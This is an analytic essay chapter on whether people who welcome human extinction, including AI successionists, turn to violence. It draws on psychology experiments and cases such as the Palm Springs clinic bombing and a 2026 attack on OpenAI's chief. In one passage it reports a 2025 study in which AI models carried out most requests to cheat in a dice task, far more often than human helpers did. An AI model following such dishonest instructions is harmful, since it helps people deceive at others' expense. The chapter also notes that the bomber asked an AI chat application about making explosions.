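Joking can also hide intent. Before Brenton Tarrant killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, he announced his intentions on 8chan, an anonymous message board. Where people constantly joke about massacres, readers may not recognise a real announcement, and an attacker who is challenged before he acts can claim to be joking.

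Jokes may also change the group. If everyone jokes about killing off humanity, anyone who objects looks humourless, so members may stop objecting. A newcomer may not realise that the others are joking. In one experiment, people who had seen trolling comments went on to write more of their own, which gives some support to the idea that jokes can change a group. But the study measured rude comments, which are very different from violence.

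Someone who talks about violence for attention or as a joke can also come to feel that they have to act on it. Announcing an intention sometimes satisfies people enough that they don't carry it out, but an audience that calls the speaker a coward or promises fame could make them more likely to act. One shooter Lankford discusses, from 1997, had planned only to kill himself. By his own account, he decided to kill others after a friend said it would make him famous across the world.

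### How to test the innocent explanations

"Only joking" and "wants attention" are guesses about a person's motives, and some observations fit one better than the other.

| What the person does | "Only joking" | "Wants attention" |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the remark back when someone takes it seriously | Weakly for, since a serious person may also back down | Slightly against, if it ends the attention |
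| Says the same thing in private to a trusted friend | Against | Against, unless the friend is the audience |
| Makes equally outrageous remarks about everything | For | Little help either way |
| Posts more when people react and loses interest when they don't | Little help either way | For |
| Goes further each time the audience gets bored | Against, if the humour disappears | For, but worrying in itself |
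| Writes the same thing in a diary | Against | Against, unless they expect others to read it |
| Chooses a victim or gets a weapon | Strongly against | No help: fame-seekers do this too |

An observation helps a listener tell joking from sincerity only if it is much more likely under one than the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 of 100 people who say humanity should end are joking and ten mean it. When challenged, 81 of the jokers and six of the sincere people say it was a joke. About 7 percent of those 87 are sincere, only slightly below the original 10 percent. Now suppose that nine of the jokers and eight of the sincere people repeat the statement in private. Nearly half of those 17 are sincere. This is why a private repetition should concern a listener much more than a denial should reassure them. Even the eight who mean it may have no wish to hurt anyone.

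It is better to ask someone in private whether they meant what they said. An audience gives a joker a reason to keep the joke going and an attention-seeker a reason to go further, so a public challenge can prompt more of the statements that worried the listener. A plain question in private makes it easy for someone who was joking to say so. Outside help is still needed if the person has made preparations for an attack, even if they laugh them off.

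## Is it easier to accept the death of everyone than to hurt one person?

Someone who sincerely thinks humanity should end may still be unable to hurt anybody, because humanity is more abstract than a neighbour. On this argument, a person can calmly approve of eight billion deaths and still be horrified at the thought of pushing one old man down the stairs. The argument depends on two claims: that people feel little about deaths in the billions, and that they recoil from harming one person themselves. Psychologists have found some support for the first. The second is probably true of killing, but experiments with milder harm have produced troubling evidence against it.

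The argument matters only for supporters who say they would accept the killing, because those who reject it are being consistent when they refuse to hurt a neighbour.

### Why billions of deaths can leave people cold

Psychological distance is how remote an event or victim feels, in time, space, likelihood or personal connection. Extinction by AI is remote in nearly all these ways, because it lies in the future, may never happen, and most of the victims would be strangers in other countries. But "everyone" includes the speaker's own children and friends, so someone who accepts the idea calmly has probably not pictured them.

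Large numbers can numb people too. The psychologist Paul Slovic (2023), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, a paper that first came out in 2007, compares our response to deaths with our response to light. The brightness we perceive grows more slowly than the light's real intensity, roughly according to the formula

perceived size = (real size)^β

where β is usually less than 1. If β is 0.5, as in some studies of brightness, a light that is four times as intense looks only twice as bright. If deaths worked the same way, eight billion of them would feel about 89,000 times as bad as one. That exponent comes from lamps, so the figure is only an illustration, but it gives an idea of how much feeling could go missing. The biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, whom Slovic quotes, would have risked his life for one suffering man but said of nuclear war, "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering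 by a hundred million."

In one study Slovic describes, people decided how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were. People required about eleven times as many lives saved for the same grant, apparently because 9,000 looks small beside 290,000.

The identifiable-victim effect is the tendency to do more for a particular person than for anonymous or statistical victims. In the best-known experiment, people could give part of their earnings to a charity after reading about either Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old in Mali, or millions of hungry people in Africa. They gave much more to Rokia, and less to her when the statistics accompanied her story. According to *Compassion Fade*, a set of four studies of donations, warm feelings towards people in need are strongest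 for one child and already weaker for two.

However, the effect may be tiny or absent. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of repeated experiments, records that Maier and colleagues reran the Rokia experiment in 2024 and found no effect. *The elusive power of the individual victim* likewise found no difference between charity appeals about one victim and those about many. A name and a photograph may therefore not change how a supporter of extinction feels.

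These experiments are also about failing to help, which is different from doing harm. Slovic wanted to know why decent people ignore genocide, and nearly all of those people would never take part in one. Numbness can explain why someone feels no distress when thinking about extinction, but it doesn't predict whether they would hurt a person in front of them.

### What people picture when they judge extinction

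Most people seem to think about the victims when asked about extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, began by asking 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 143 said yes while 40 said no. They had already excluded people who failed an attention check, so careless answers probably don't explain all 40. Some of the 40 may have reasoned that nobody would be left to mind. "Not bad" is much weaker than "good", but the result suggests that calm acceptance of extinction is a fairly common opinion, far more common than violence.

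The main experiments used a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead, or between 80 percent and 100 percent dead. Choosing the second meant they thought extinction was uniquely bad, since only extinction rules out recovery.

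Other participants read altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, they read that any survivors' descendants would live in a very long and happy future. The table shows the percentage who judged extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected. The last column covers 71 people who considered preventing such disasters the most important cause.

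| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The standard version alone doesn't show why most people chose the first difference. They may have cared about the victims, or they may have chosen it because 80 percent is more than 20 percent. Numbness would also produce this answer, because in the formula above, with β at 0.5, the last fifth of humanity would add only about 12 percent to the feeling. The zebra and sterility versions are more informative because they use the same percentages as the standard version. In Britain, about twice as many people judged extinction uniquely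 bad in the sterility version, where nobody had to die, as in the standard version, which suggests that they had been focusing on the deaths. The American sterility result was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

This complicates the claim that humanity is only an abstraction, since ordinary people who read about everyone dying apparently do respond to the deaths. Supporters of extinction may therefore need to avoid thinking about them, for instance by imagining a quiet handover or an empty, peaceful planet. The Schubert study did not test this, and its method would have missed many supporters, because anyone who ranked extinction above another outcome was not asked the second question. In the standard British version, 44 of 257 people gave an unexpected ranking, though some may have misread the instructions.

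The answers also depended on the description. Adding a few sentences to it raised the British figure from 23 to 77 percent. If most people's judgements about extinction change this easily, a single remark about it probably doesn't express a settled conviction.

### Imagined shocks and real ones

If people recoil from harm when it becomes real, they should harm others less in a laboratory than they say they would on paper. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) tested this with money and electric shocks. The researchers gave each participant £20 and said that another volunteer would receive 20 painful shocks. The participant could pay up to £1 per shock to weaken or cancel it. The researchers promised to multiply whatever money was left by a random number, so a participant might take home as much as £200.

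The participant met the other volunteer, felt a mild sample shock, and then watched a video of the volunteer's hand after each decision. The volunteer was in fact working with the researchers, and the videos showed shocks given earlier. The researchers excluded four participants who seriously doubted the set-up.

The 20 people who faced this situation kept an average of £12.52, and all of them kept some of the money. Another 26 people only read a short description of it and said they would keep an average of £1.53, with 7 percent saying they would keep any. People therefore did more harm in the real situation than others said they would. In a separate survey, 74 percent of people had predicted the opposite.

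A second experiment made the imaginary version more lifelike in steps. One group read a fuller description, another worked through all 20 decisions on a computer, and a third also met the volunteer and felt the sample shock. The money and the further shocks were still imaginary. People said they would keep more money at each step, and the last group kept about as much as those who had played for real. So meeting the victim did not make people more protective, which counts against the view that seeing someone's face is enough to stop us from hurting them. But the mild sample shock may have reassured participants, and the result needs repeating because the last group had only 15 people.

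*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018) studied whether people would cause one harm to prevent a larger one. Students entered a room with two cages connected to a shock machine. They were told that in 20 seconds the five mice in one cage would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless they pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in the other. No mouse was actually shocked. Of the 192 students who made the choice in the laboratory, 16 percent did not press the button, while 34 percent of the 83 who only read about the choice said they would not press it.

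More people were also willing to shock the single mouse when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. But they did it to spare five others, which may be kind, so it would be odd to call them crueller. Paying less to protect a stranger, by contrast, is selfish. The two results are alike only in that people were more willing to cause pain than the hypothetical version suggested.

Students' answers to ten other imaginary dilemmas did not predict what they did with the real button, but did predict how uncomfortable they felt and how much they doubted their choice. These results call for caution, partly because participants on average put the chance that no shock would come at 55 percent, although leaving out the firmest doubters did not change the results. Colman, Gold and Pulford also point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that earlier studies had already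 compared real and imagined dilemmas, and that this one replaced the usual human deaths with shocks to mice.

In a later study, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants chose whether to let two human volunteers receive a real, painful shock or to give it to a third. Here, their answers to imaginary dilemmas did predict their choices moderately well, though Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "very modest". Being physically closer to the volunteers made no significant difference. When participants faced the same choice again, about a third switched, mostly to share the pain out fairly. They had just seen who got hurt, and the usual written puzzle doesn't allow for that kind of fairness.

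*The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* offers one explanation of such gaps. People imagine a dilemma in a calm state but face it in an emotional one, and they are bad at predicting how the emotion will change their choice. It can make them more or less willing to do harm, so "I would never hurt anyone" and "I would kill them all if I could" are both weaker evidence than they sound.

None of these experiments involved anything close to killing. The shocks were brief, an experimenter had arranged them, and participants could assume that a university would not let anyone come to serious harm. FeldmanHall and colleagues also offered money, which nobody is offering supporters of extinction. How rarely people kill, even after fantasising about it, is better evidence that they recoil from killing. Most people probably could not kill a neighbour, whether or not they approve of extinction.

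### The imaginary button

Discussions of extinction often turn to a button that would end all life at once. In 2024, members of an online forum for debating AI risks held an informal poll on whether they would press one, and somebody soon voted yes. A commenter thought the rules made the choice too pleasant and wrote a harsher version, in which a superintelligence without consciousness destroys all life on Earth, causes enormous suffering in the process, and then shuts down. Two people voted to release it and three voted not to.

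Five anonymous votes cannot show how common the wish is, and nobody knows why those two voted yes. Commenters suggested depression, mischief, and negative utilitarianism (the view that reducing suffering matters more than anything else) as explanations. One person who voted no saw nothing wrong with pressing the original button, since nobody would be left to experience being dead, but worried that voting yes in public might do some harm.

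Asking whether someone would press a hypothetical button helps show what they value because it removes every practical obstacle, but for the same reason the answer is a weaker guide to how they would behave. Pressing a button takes a second and requires no effort or skill, whereas an attacker needs weeks or months and could reconsider on any of those days.

Someone who presses the button also never sees the victims or faces blame. Nobody begs or runs away, and afterwards there are no grieving parents, no police and no trial. A real attacker would leave survivors who knew what the attacker had done. Suppose instead that each press killed one person, whose face appeared on a screen. The result would eventually be the same, but at one press a second, without sleep, it would take about 250 years. Presumably, few people who would press the first button would still be pressing the second after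 a minute.

One commenter was nearly certain that somebody would press a real doom button if everyone had one. This could be true even if almost nobody wanted to, because one person in eight billion would be enough. But we learn very little from this about a person who says they would press it. Even someone who says so sincerely is only on the fourth rung of the ladder, willingness to help, because they have no plan to do anything.

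### When abstraction makes harm easier

Abstraction helps explain why a supporter might be harmless, but it can also weaken whatever would have stopped them from hurting people. FeldmanHall and colleagues describe two versions of the trolley problem. People will flip a switch that diverts a runaway trolley from five people and kills one, but almost all refuse to push somebody into its path, though both acts kill one person to save five. They accept a death more easily when they cause it from a distance and never touch the victim. The study with human volunteers found no such effect of distance on real choices, but its participants could see the victims wherever they stood, and nobody died.

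The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people set aside their own standards so they can do harm without guilt. They may tell themselves that the harm serves a higher purpose, describe it in mild words, blame whoever gave the order, ignore the results, or think of the victims as less than human. Arguments for extinction offer several of these justifications. Replacing humanity with something better is a higher purpose, "succession" is a mild word for everyone's death, and calling humanity a cancer makes killing sound like medical treatment. A person who already wants to hurt people could use these ideas to excuse it, though someone who merely likes the argument may never do so.

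People can also stop feeling responsible when other people or a machine are involved. One participant in Bostyn's human study let the shock go to the original two because "I did not want to be responsible for who was the victim". Many supporters of extinction similarly leave the killing to AI. This makes them less likely to attack anybody themselves, but they may also feel less responsible for actions that bring extinction closer, such as building the AI.

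*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured how people behave when a machine can do the wrong thing for them. In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned a cent for each point reported, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

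| How people reported the rolls | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote an exact rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the machine to copy | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, had almost the same result. Köbis and colleagues think a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without telling one. This is plausible, but the dial exaggerates the contrast. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so a person who turned it at random would have been counted as honest about 14 percent of the time, very close to the actual figure. The main findings did hold when the researchers measured how far the reports departed from the truth instead of sorting people into groups.

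When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they asked for about as much cheating from a human helper as from a machine. But human helpers carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models carried out about 60 to 95 percent. All four models were from 2024 or earlier, so the rates for current models may be quite different. The human refusals still matter because a person who wants something terrible done has usually needed help from other people, some of whom have refused.

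Lying about dice is very different from violence. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying, and there was no obvious victim. In a similar experiment on tax, cheating reduced a donation to the Red Cross, which is closer to harm but still very different from hurting someone. Many people who would lie for small sums would never hit anyone. The study supports a narrower point, that people may allow more wrongdoing when they don't have to ask for it explicitly or do it themselves.

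### One person, three questions

If the argument from abstraction is right, support for extinction will weaken as the deaths come closer. Imagine asking a woman called Ruth, who says AI should replace humanity, three questions. Would it be acceptable if AI painlessly killed everyone in a hundred years? What if it did so next year? What if it did so next year and her friend Daniel was among the dead?

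The first two questions differ in who dies as well as when. Hardly anyone alive today will be here in a century, so the victims in the second question are different people, and they include Ruth. The third question adds no deaths, because Daniel was already part of "everyone". Ruth has learned only that somebody has mentioned him.

| Ruth's three answers | What may explain them | What they leave open |
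|---|---|---|
| Yes, no, no | A century feels remote, or she objects to killing people who are now alive. | Whether she would ever accept harm to a stranger |
| Yes, yes, no | She had not pictured anyone in particular, or she makes an exception for people she loves. | How she regards people she doesn't love |
| Yes, yes, yes | She has thought it through, wants to look consistent, or has stopped caring about anyone, Daniel included. | Whether she would do anything about it |

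If Ruth changes her mind when Daniel is named, her approval probably depended on not thinking about individuals. She may still have meant both answers. Similarly, in an Israeli study that Slovic describes, people gave more to save one sick child than to save a group of eight, but when they had to choose between one child and the other seven, most chose the group. Putting the questions side by side can change the answer, so it would be worth asking a different person about Daniel first and the distant future last.

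Nobody seems to have run this test, and even a clear result would be weak evidence of whether someone is dangerous. Someone who answers yes to all three questions may be a philosopher who has never hit anyone. Saying no when asked about Daniel is only mildly reassuring, because people who attack strangers often have friends they would never harm.

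## Who has gone from wishing for extinction to violence?

A few people who wanted all or most of humanity dead have gone on to attack someone. None of them could have caused an extinction, and they attacked targets within reach, such as a clinic, a subway or their own school. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have attacked anyone because they welcomed extinction by AI. The closest case is a man who wanted humanity to end for other reasons and bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025.

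### The Palm Springs bombing

Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, drove a car bomb to the American Reproductive Centers on a Saturday morning and detonated it. The explosion killed him, wrecked the clinic and damaged nearby buildings. Four bystanders went to hospital and later went home, Doug Kari reported for a local newspaper. The clinic was closed, and its embryos survived because staff stored them elsewhere.

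Investigators attributed the attack to Bartkus's "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* summarises this as the belief that nobody should come into the world without consenting to it, and that not existing is best. In a 30-minute recording quoted in The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025), Bartkus said that he was angry to exist and that "nobody got my consent to bring me here". On a website, he called his view promortalism but looked forward to "sterilizing this planet of the disease of life". Pozzoli's *Murder of the Universe?* (2025) concludes that he was really an efilist, since he wanted all conscious life to end.

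He also said in the recording that the attack was meant "to get people's attention", and he complained that social media companies censored efilists. He tried to livestream the bombing. He also wrote answers to questions he expected people to ask, a format Pozzoli traces to the man who attacked the Christchurch mosques. He chose an IVF clinic because it stood for everything he opposed.

According to prosecutors, Bartkus had help from Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from a Seattle suburb. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that the two met in antinatalist forums and bonded over what an FBI official called a "shared belief that people shouldn't exist". The table combines dates from the case against Park with dates from news reports.

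| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Park writes in an antinatalist forum about recruiting others to the movement. |
| October 2022 | Park starts to buy material that can be used in explosives. |
| By mid-2024 | The two men are visiting each other. |
| 22 January 2025 | Bartkus asks an AI chat application how to make powerful explosions. |
| 25 January to 8 February | Park stays with Bartkus, and they run "experiments" in the garage. |
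| March | Park looks online for antinatalists near his home who would join protests. |
| 20 April | A close friend of Bartkus dies. |
| Mid-May | Park pays for another shipment to Bartkus. |
| 17 May | Bartkus bombs the clinic. |
| 21 May | Park flies to Europe. |
| 30 May | Polish authorities detain him. |
| 3 June | FBI agents arrest him in New York. |
| 24 June | Park dies in a federal jail in Los Angeles. |

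The medical examiner ruled Park's death a suicide, according to Kent Reporter's *Kent man charged in fertility clinic bombing died by suicide* and Free Malaysia Today's *Suspect in California fertility clinic bombing took own life at jail* (2025). With both men dead, no court tested the evidence against Park.

The dates make it harder to blame the bombing on grief. Under the heading "What finally put you over the edge?", the website cites the death of Bartkus's best friend, and his father told the Long Beach Post that his son had loved her deeply. *Fringe theories, a friend's death and massive explosives* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that a police bulletin described him as more depressed after she died. But she died nearly three months after the conversation with the AI and the experiments in the garage. Her death may have determined when he attacked, or removed his last reason not to.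 It could explain the whole plan only if the experiments began as a hobby, which is conceivable because he had built rockets since childhood.

Park had talked for much longer. His relatives told investigators that he had made promortalist statements since high school. For well over a decade, anyone who dismissed them as talk would apparently have been right. His public posts did not reveal the change either. In March 2025, a few weeks after he had allegedly helped with the experiments, he wrote that he wanted to "start some protests or just any in-person events". Nobody replied publicly, so a person who read only that post would have taken him for a peaceful activist with no followers.

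Relatives of Bartkus knew about the experiments but did not raise any concerns with officials. They may have thought he was building rockets again. In announcing the charges, prosecutors did not claim that the AI's answers had helped him.

Experts disagreed about how much the philosophy explains. Brian Levin, who founded an extremism research centre at a California university, described a suicidal and unstable young man who had distorted an obscure idea to justify his death. Bartkus wrote that he had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods and relationships. Prosecutors put more weight on his ideology. The two accounts are compatible, since despair may explain why he wanted to die, and his beliefs why he chose a fertility clinic. The attack made no sense as a way to reduce suffering, because it hurt bystanders and destroyed no embryos. It makes more sense as a suicide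 that he hoped would also publicise efilism.

### Killers who expected survivors, and some who didn't

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, came much closer to mass killing. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalyptic war was coming and that his followers would survive it. In March 1995, members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The trains they chose all passed through the district that houses Japan's ministries and the headquarters of the Tokyo police, who were about to raid the group. So even a group that expected the end of the world attacked partly to stop the police.

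In 1972, Chicago police arrested two college students who had founded a group called R.I.S.E. The students believed that humanity was ruining the planet, and planned to kill nearly everyone with disease and repopulate the Earth with a chosen few. They then scaled the plan down to poisoning the water supply around Chicago. The plot failed before anyone was hurt, partly because it depended on recruits, some of whom refused and went to the authorities.

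Neither group wanted extinction in the strict sense, because both expected to survive. Some school attackers did write that everyone should die. One of the two students who killed 12 pupils and a teacher at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999 had written in his journal that he wanted to kill mankind and that no one should survive. In 2007, an 18-year-old who had said online that humanity was overrated killed eight people at his school in Jokela, Finland.

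More recently, teenagers attacked Abundant Life Christian School in Wisconsin and Antioch High School in Tennessee. *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025) describes the writings they left behind as a mixture of racial hatred, despair and admiration for earlier killers. The Antioch attacker proclaimed that no lives matter, but may not have meant it, because someone who hates particular races evidently thinks some lives matter more than others. "No Lives Matter" is also the name of an online network that celebrates mass killers, so the attacker may have been repeating a slogan to impress its members.

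### The label "nihilistic violent extremism"

American officials now classify some of these cases as nihilistic violent extremism. In court papers from 2025, federal prosecutors use the term for people who commit crimes mainly out of hatred for society as a whole and a desire to make it collapse. They apply it especially to 764, an international online network whose members exploit and abuse children. No Lives Matter is an offshoot of 764. After the Palm Springs bombing, the FBI said Bartkus had "nihilistic ideations".

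The label lets investigators classify attackers who are neither jihadists nor white supremacists, but it fits Bartkus badly. A nihilist thinks nothing has moral value. As the extremism researcher Marc-André Argentino explains in Baumgartner's article, efilists believe they have a moral duty to end suffering, so they are not nihilists. Bartkus was making a moral complaint when he said nobody had asked for his consent. Anyone trying to talk him out of the attack would have needed to know this, because an appeal to his victims' suffering might have influenced him but not a member of 764.

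The category also combines people with very different aims. Members of 764 abuse children for status in the network, some school attackers want fame, and philosophical pessimists want suffering to stop. If officials count them together, evidence about one group may mislead them about another. Pozzoli could find no case of violent extremism linked to efilism before the bombing, although people had been promoting the idea online since the late 2000s. Baumgartner calls the bombing the "logical endpoint" of a movement that glorifies the end of all sentient life, but if the belief logically led to violence, more of its adherents should have become violent.

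The prosecutors' definition at least requires a crime, so someone who only argues that humanity should end does not meet it. Successionists would be an odd fit even if they broke the law, because they hope for a more advanced civilisation rather than a collapse.

### Who would destroy the world if they could?

Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, complained that people who study existential risk think a lot about dangerous technologies and very little about who would use them. Torres imagined two worlds. In one, almost everybody has access to a weapon that could destroy the world, but they are all peaceful. The other has only one such weapon but is more dangerous, because the quarter of the population who can get at it are psychopaths.

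Most terrorists would not want to destroy the world, Torres argues, because their goals require people to be alive. The Irish Republican Army could hardly have united Ireland by exterminating the Irish. Torres names four kinds of people who might want to:

- apocalyptic terrorists, who believe that the world must be destroyed to be saved;
- negative utilitarians, since there can be no human suffering without humans;
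- future ecoterrorists who see human extinction as necessary to save the biosphere;
- "idiosyncratic" individuals, such as school shooters, who want to kill as many people as possible before they die.

Torres developed this into a framework of "agential risk" in 2018 and later revised it. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) adds that people with the same motive can have different aims: to kill a large part of humanity, to destroy civilisation, to start a worldwide war, or to cause extinction. R.I.S.E. seems to have aimed to kill a large part of humanity, and Aum Shinrikyo to start a worldwide war. Theodore Kaczynski, who posted bombs to scientists and others for 17 years, wanted civilisation to collapse but did not want humans to die out. Of the attackers described here, only Bartkus and some of the school shooters appear to have aimed for extinction.

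The framework is more useful for working out what a person might want than for predicting what they will do. In 2016, Torres thought that negative utilitarians might become dangerous only once world-destroying technology was widely available, and that they would prefer weapons likely to kill everyone over ones that would cause more suffering. But Bartkus, whose website cited negative utilitarianism among its influences, carried out an attack that caused suffering and had no chance of ending suffering, which suggests that a person who cannot destroy the world may settle for a symbolic attack.

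The 2016 list does not include successionists, though it does include superintelligent machines as a danger in their own right. A successionist who wanted to hasten extinction could work on AI and would have little reason to attack a stranger.

### People with similar beliefs who stayed peaceful

The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants the outcome that Bartkus wanted, at least for humans. Les Knight, a teacher in Portland, Oregon, who had a vasectomy in his twenties, launched it in 1991. The movement has no formal membership, so nobody can count its supporters or track what they do. But it has spread its message for 35 years, and there seems to be no record of an attack by a supporter. It asks people only to stop having children, so supporters without children are already doing all it asks.

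Academic antinatalists have a similar record. David Benatar has defended antinatalism in books and journals for decades and has denied any association with people who would impose it by force. According to Levin, the antinatalist movement that Bartkus linked to has condemned violence.

Efilists are a more mixed group. Their main forum on Reddit had a rule against violent speech, though Pozzoli suspects that the moderators were partly trying to keep Reddit from closing it. Several prominent efilists have excused violence or played it down, and some have openly called for it. Some threats in these communities target pregnant women. Gary Mosher, the YouTuber usually credited with inventing efilism, denounced the bombing the next day. He also complained that Bartkus had "put the entire subject in jeopardy", and told the Long Beach Post, "All causes have bad advocates." He was evidently worried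 about the reputation of his idea, which gave him a reason to oppose violence.

As far as anyone knows, successionists have also kept to talks, essays and engineering. But they have had less time to turn to violence, since the view has had an organised following for only a few years.

### What was different about the attackers?

Bartkus read the same arguments as thousands of peaceful people, so the arguments alone can't explain why he attacked. The table compares the attackers with peaceful believers on five other points.

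| | The attackers | Peaceful believers |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance | Bartkus resented his own birth and hated "pro-lifers". Aum saw the police as enemies. | Many are angry at humanity, but few seem to want revenge on anyone in particular. |
| Partner | Bartkus allegedly had Park. Aum was a large organisation, and R.I.S.E. and Columbine each began with two people. Other school attackers acted alone. | Many know others who agree with them, through forums, friends or conferences. |
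| Preparation | Months in Palm Springs and about a year at Columbine | None known |
| Personal crisis | Bartkus lost a friend and was suicidal. | Probably common, but nobody has counted |
| Chosen target | A clinic, certain subway lines, a city's water, a school | None known |

Grievance and personal crisis help least in telling the two groups apart. Almost everyone loses a friend at some point, and misanthropy is itself an angry dislike of humanity. We know about Bartkus's bereavement only because reporters and the FBI investigated his life after he died. If they investigated 100 peaceful antinatalists as thoroughly, they would presumably find bereavements, breakdowns and ruined friendships too.

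A partner can supply materials and make a plan seem normal. Supporters of extinction have no armed group to join, but Bartkus seems to have found the one helper he needed on an ordinary discussion forum. But each additional person may also reveal the plan, as the recruits in Chicago did.

The two groups differ most clearly in preparation and in the choice of a target. This is partly true by definition, since an attack requires both, but both come before the attack and other people can sometimes see them. The targets had more to do with the attackers' own lives and quarrels than with humanity in general. Several attacked their own schools, and Bartkus picked a clinic about an hour from home that represented what he was angry about.

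### Violence over AI

The violence over AI that has reached the courts so far stems from fear of the technology, not hope that it will replace us. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Prosecutors allege in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he had travelled to California to kill Altman. According to an FBI affidavit from the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), he then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters.

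Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, discusses the case in CTC Sentinel (2026). The accused reportedly had a list of names and home addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. Investigators also found online writings in which he warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. If the allegations are true, he wanted to prevent the extinction that successionists welcome.

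The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists the most serious state charges. The man pleaded not guilty in May. The Associated Press (2026) reported that his lawyer told the court the man had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI, and blamed "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm". ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that in July the defence said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment, and that a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Both the charges and the defence's account are claims, and even a conviction would not make other people who fear AI responsible for what he did.

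Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data centre in his district. A note under the doormat read "No Data Centers". People oppose data centres for many reasons, including noise, water and electricity bills, so the note doesn't show that its writer feared extinction. In July, Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026) reported that violent threats against AI companies were increasing and leading to real incidents.

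There are reasons to expect more violence from people who fear extinction by AI than from people who welcome it. Someone who believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone may see an attack as self-defence, and can easily find out who runs them. Veilleux-Lepage adds that AI often causes harm that nobody clearly decided on, so angry people may blame whoever is most visible. A person who thinks that AI should replace us is mostly getting what they want, and has nobody to stop, while development continues. If governments halted it, a successionist might blame regulators for holding back the next stage of evolution, although nothing suggests that any successionist is planning violence.

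Fear of AI is still not a useful warning sign. Two-thirds of American adults, roughly 175 million people, expect significant harm from advanced AI without proper safeguards, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone. Veilleux-Lepage warns against treating scepticism about AI as a marker of extremism. Many of the complaints about AI are legitimate, and people who find they can't get a hearing peacefully may be more likely to turn to violence.

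### Why the cases cannot give a rate

These cases show that people can go from wishing for extinction to violence, but not how often, because a list of attackers leaves out everyone who had the same wish and never became violent. The list probably includes some attackers who wrote about the end of humanity only because it sounded impressive.

The absence of attacks by people who welcome extinction by AI does allow a rough upper limit. Suppose that *n* people sincerely hold the view, and that each had the same independent chance *p* of attacking someone during 2025 and 2026. The chance that none of them attacked would be

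(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* were about 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no attack in two years would be roughly 5 percent, and a much higher *p* would make that very unlikely. The upper limit on *p* over the two years is therefore about 3 in 1,000 if there are 1,000 believers, and 3 in 100,000 if there are 100,000. Nobody knows *n*, and the calculation assumes that an attack would have made the news and that someone would have recognised the motive.

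If there are only 1,000 such people, two years without an attack are weak evidence that any one of them is harmless. But multiplying the limit for each person by the number of believers gives a limit of about three expected attacks over the two years, however many believers there are. The record so far is therefore better evidence about the danger to the public than about the person who has just told a friend that AI should replace us.

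## What signs separate intent from talk?

The best signs that someone intends violence are actions, such as choosing a target, planning how to attack it or getting a weapon. The opinion that humanity should end is a much weaker sign, because people who attack often hold the same opinions as people who only talk. Threat assessment is the practice of judging whether a particular person is moving towards violence and intervening if they are. Its methods come mostly from research on assassins, school shooters and terrorists. Nobody seems to have tested them on supporters of extinction by AI, but many of the signs involve planning an attack, which is much the same whatever the attacker believes.

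### Making a threat and posing one

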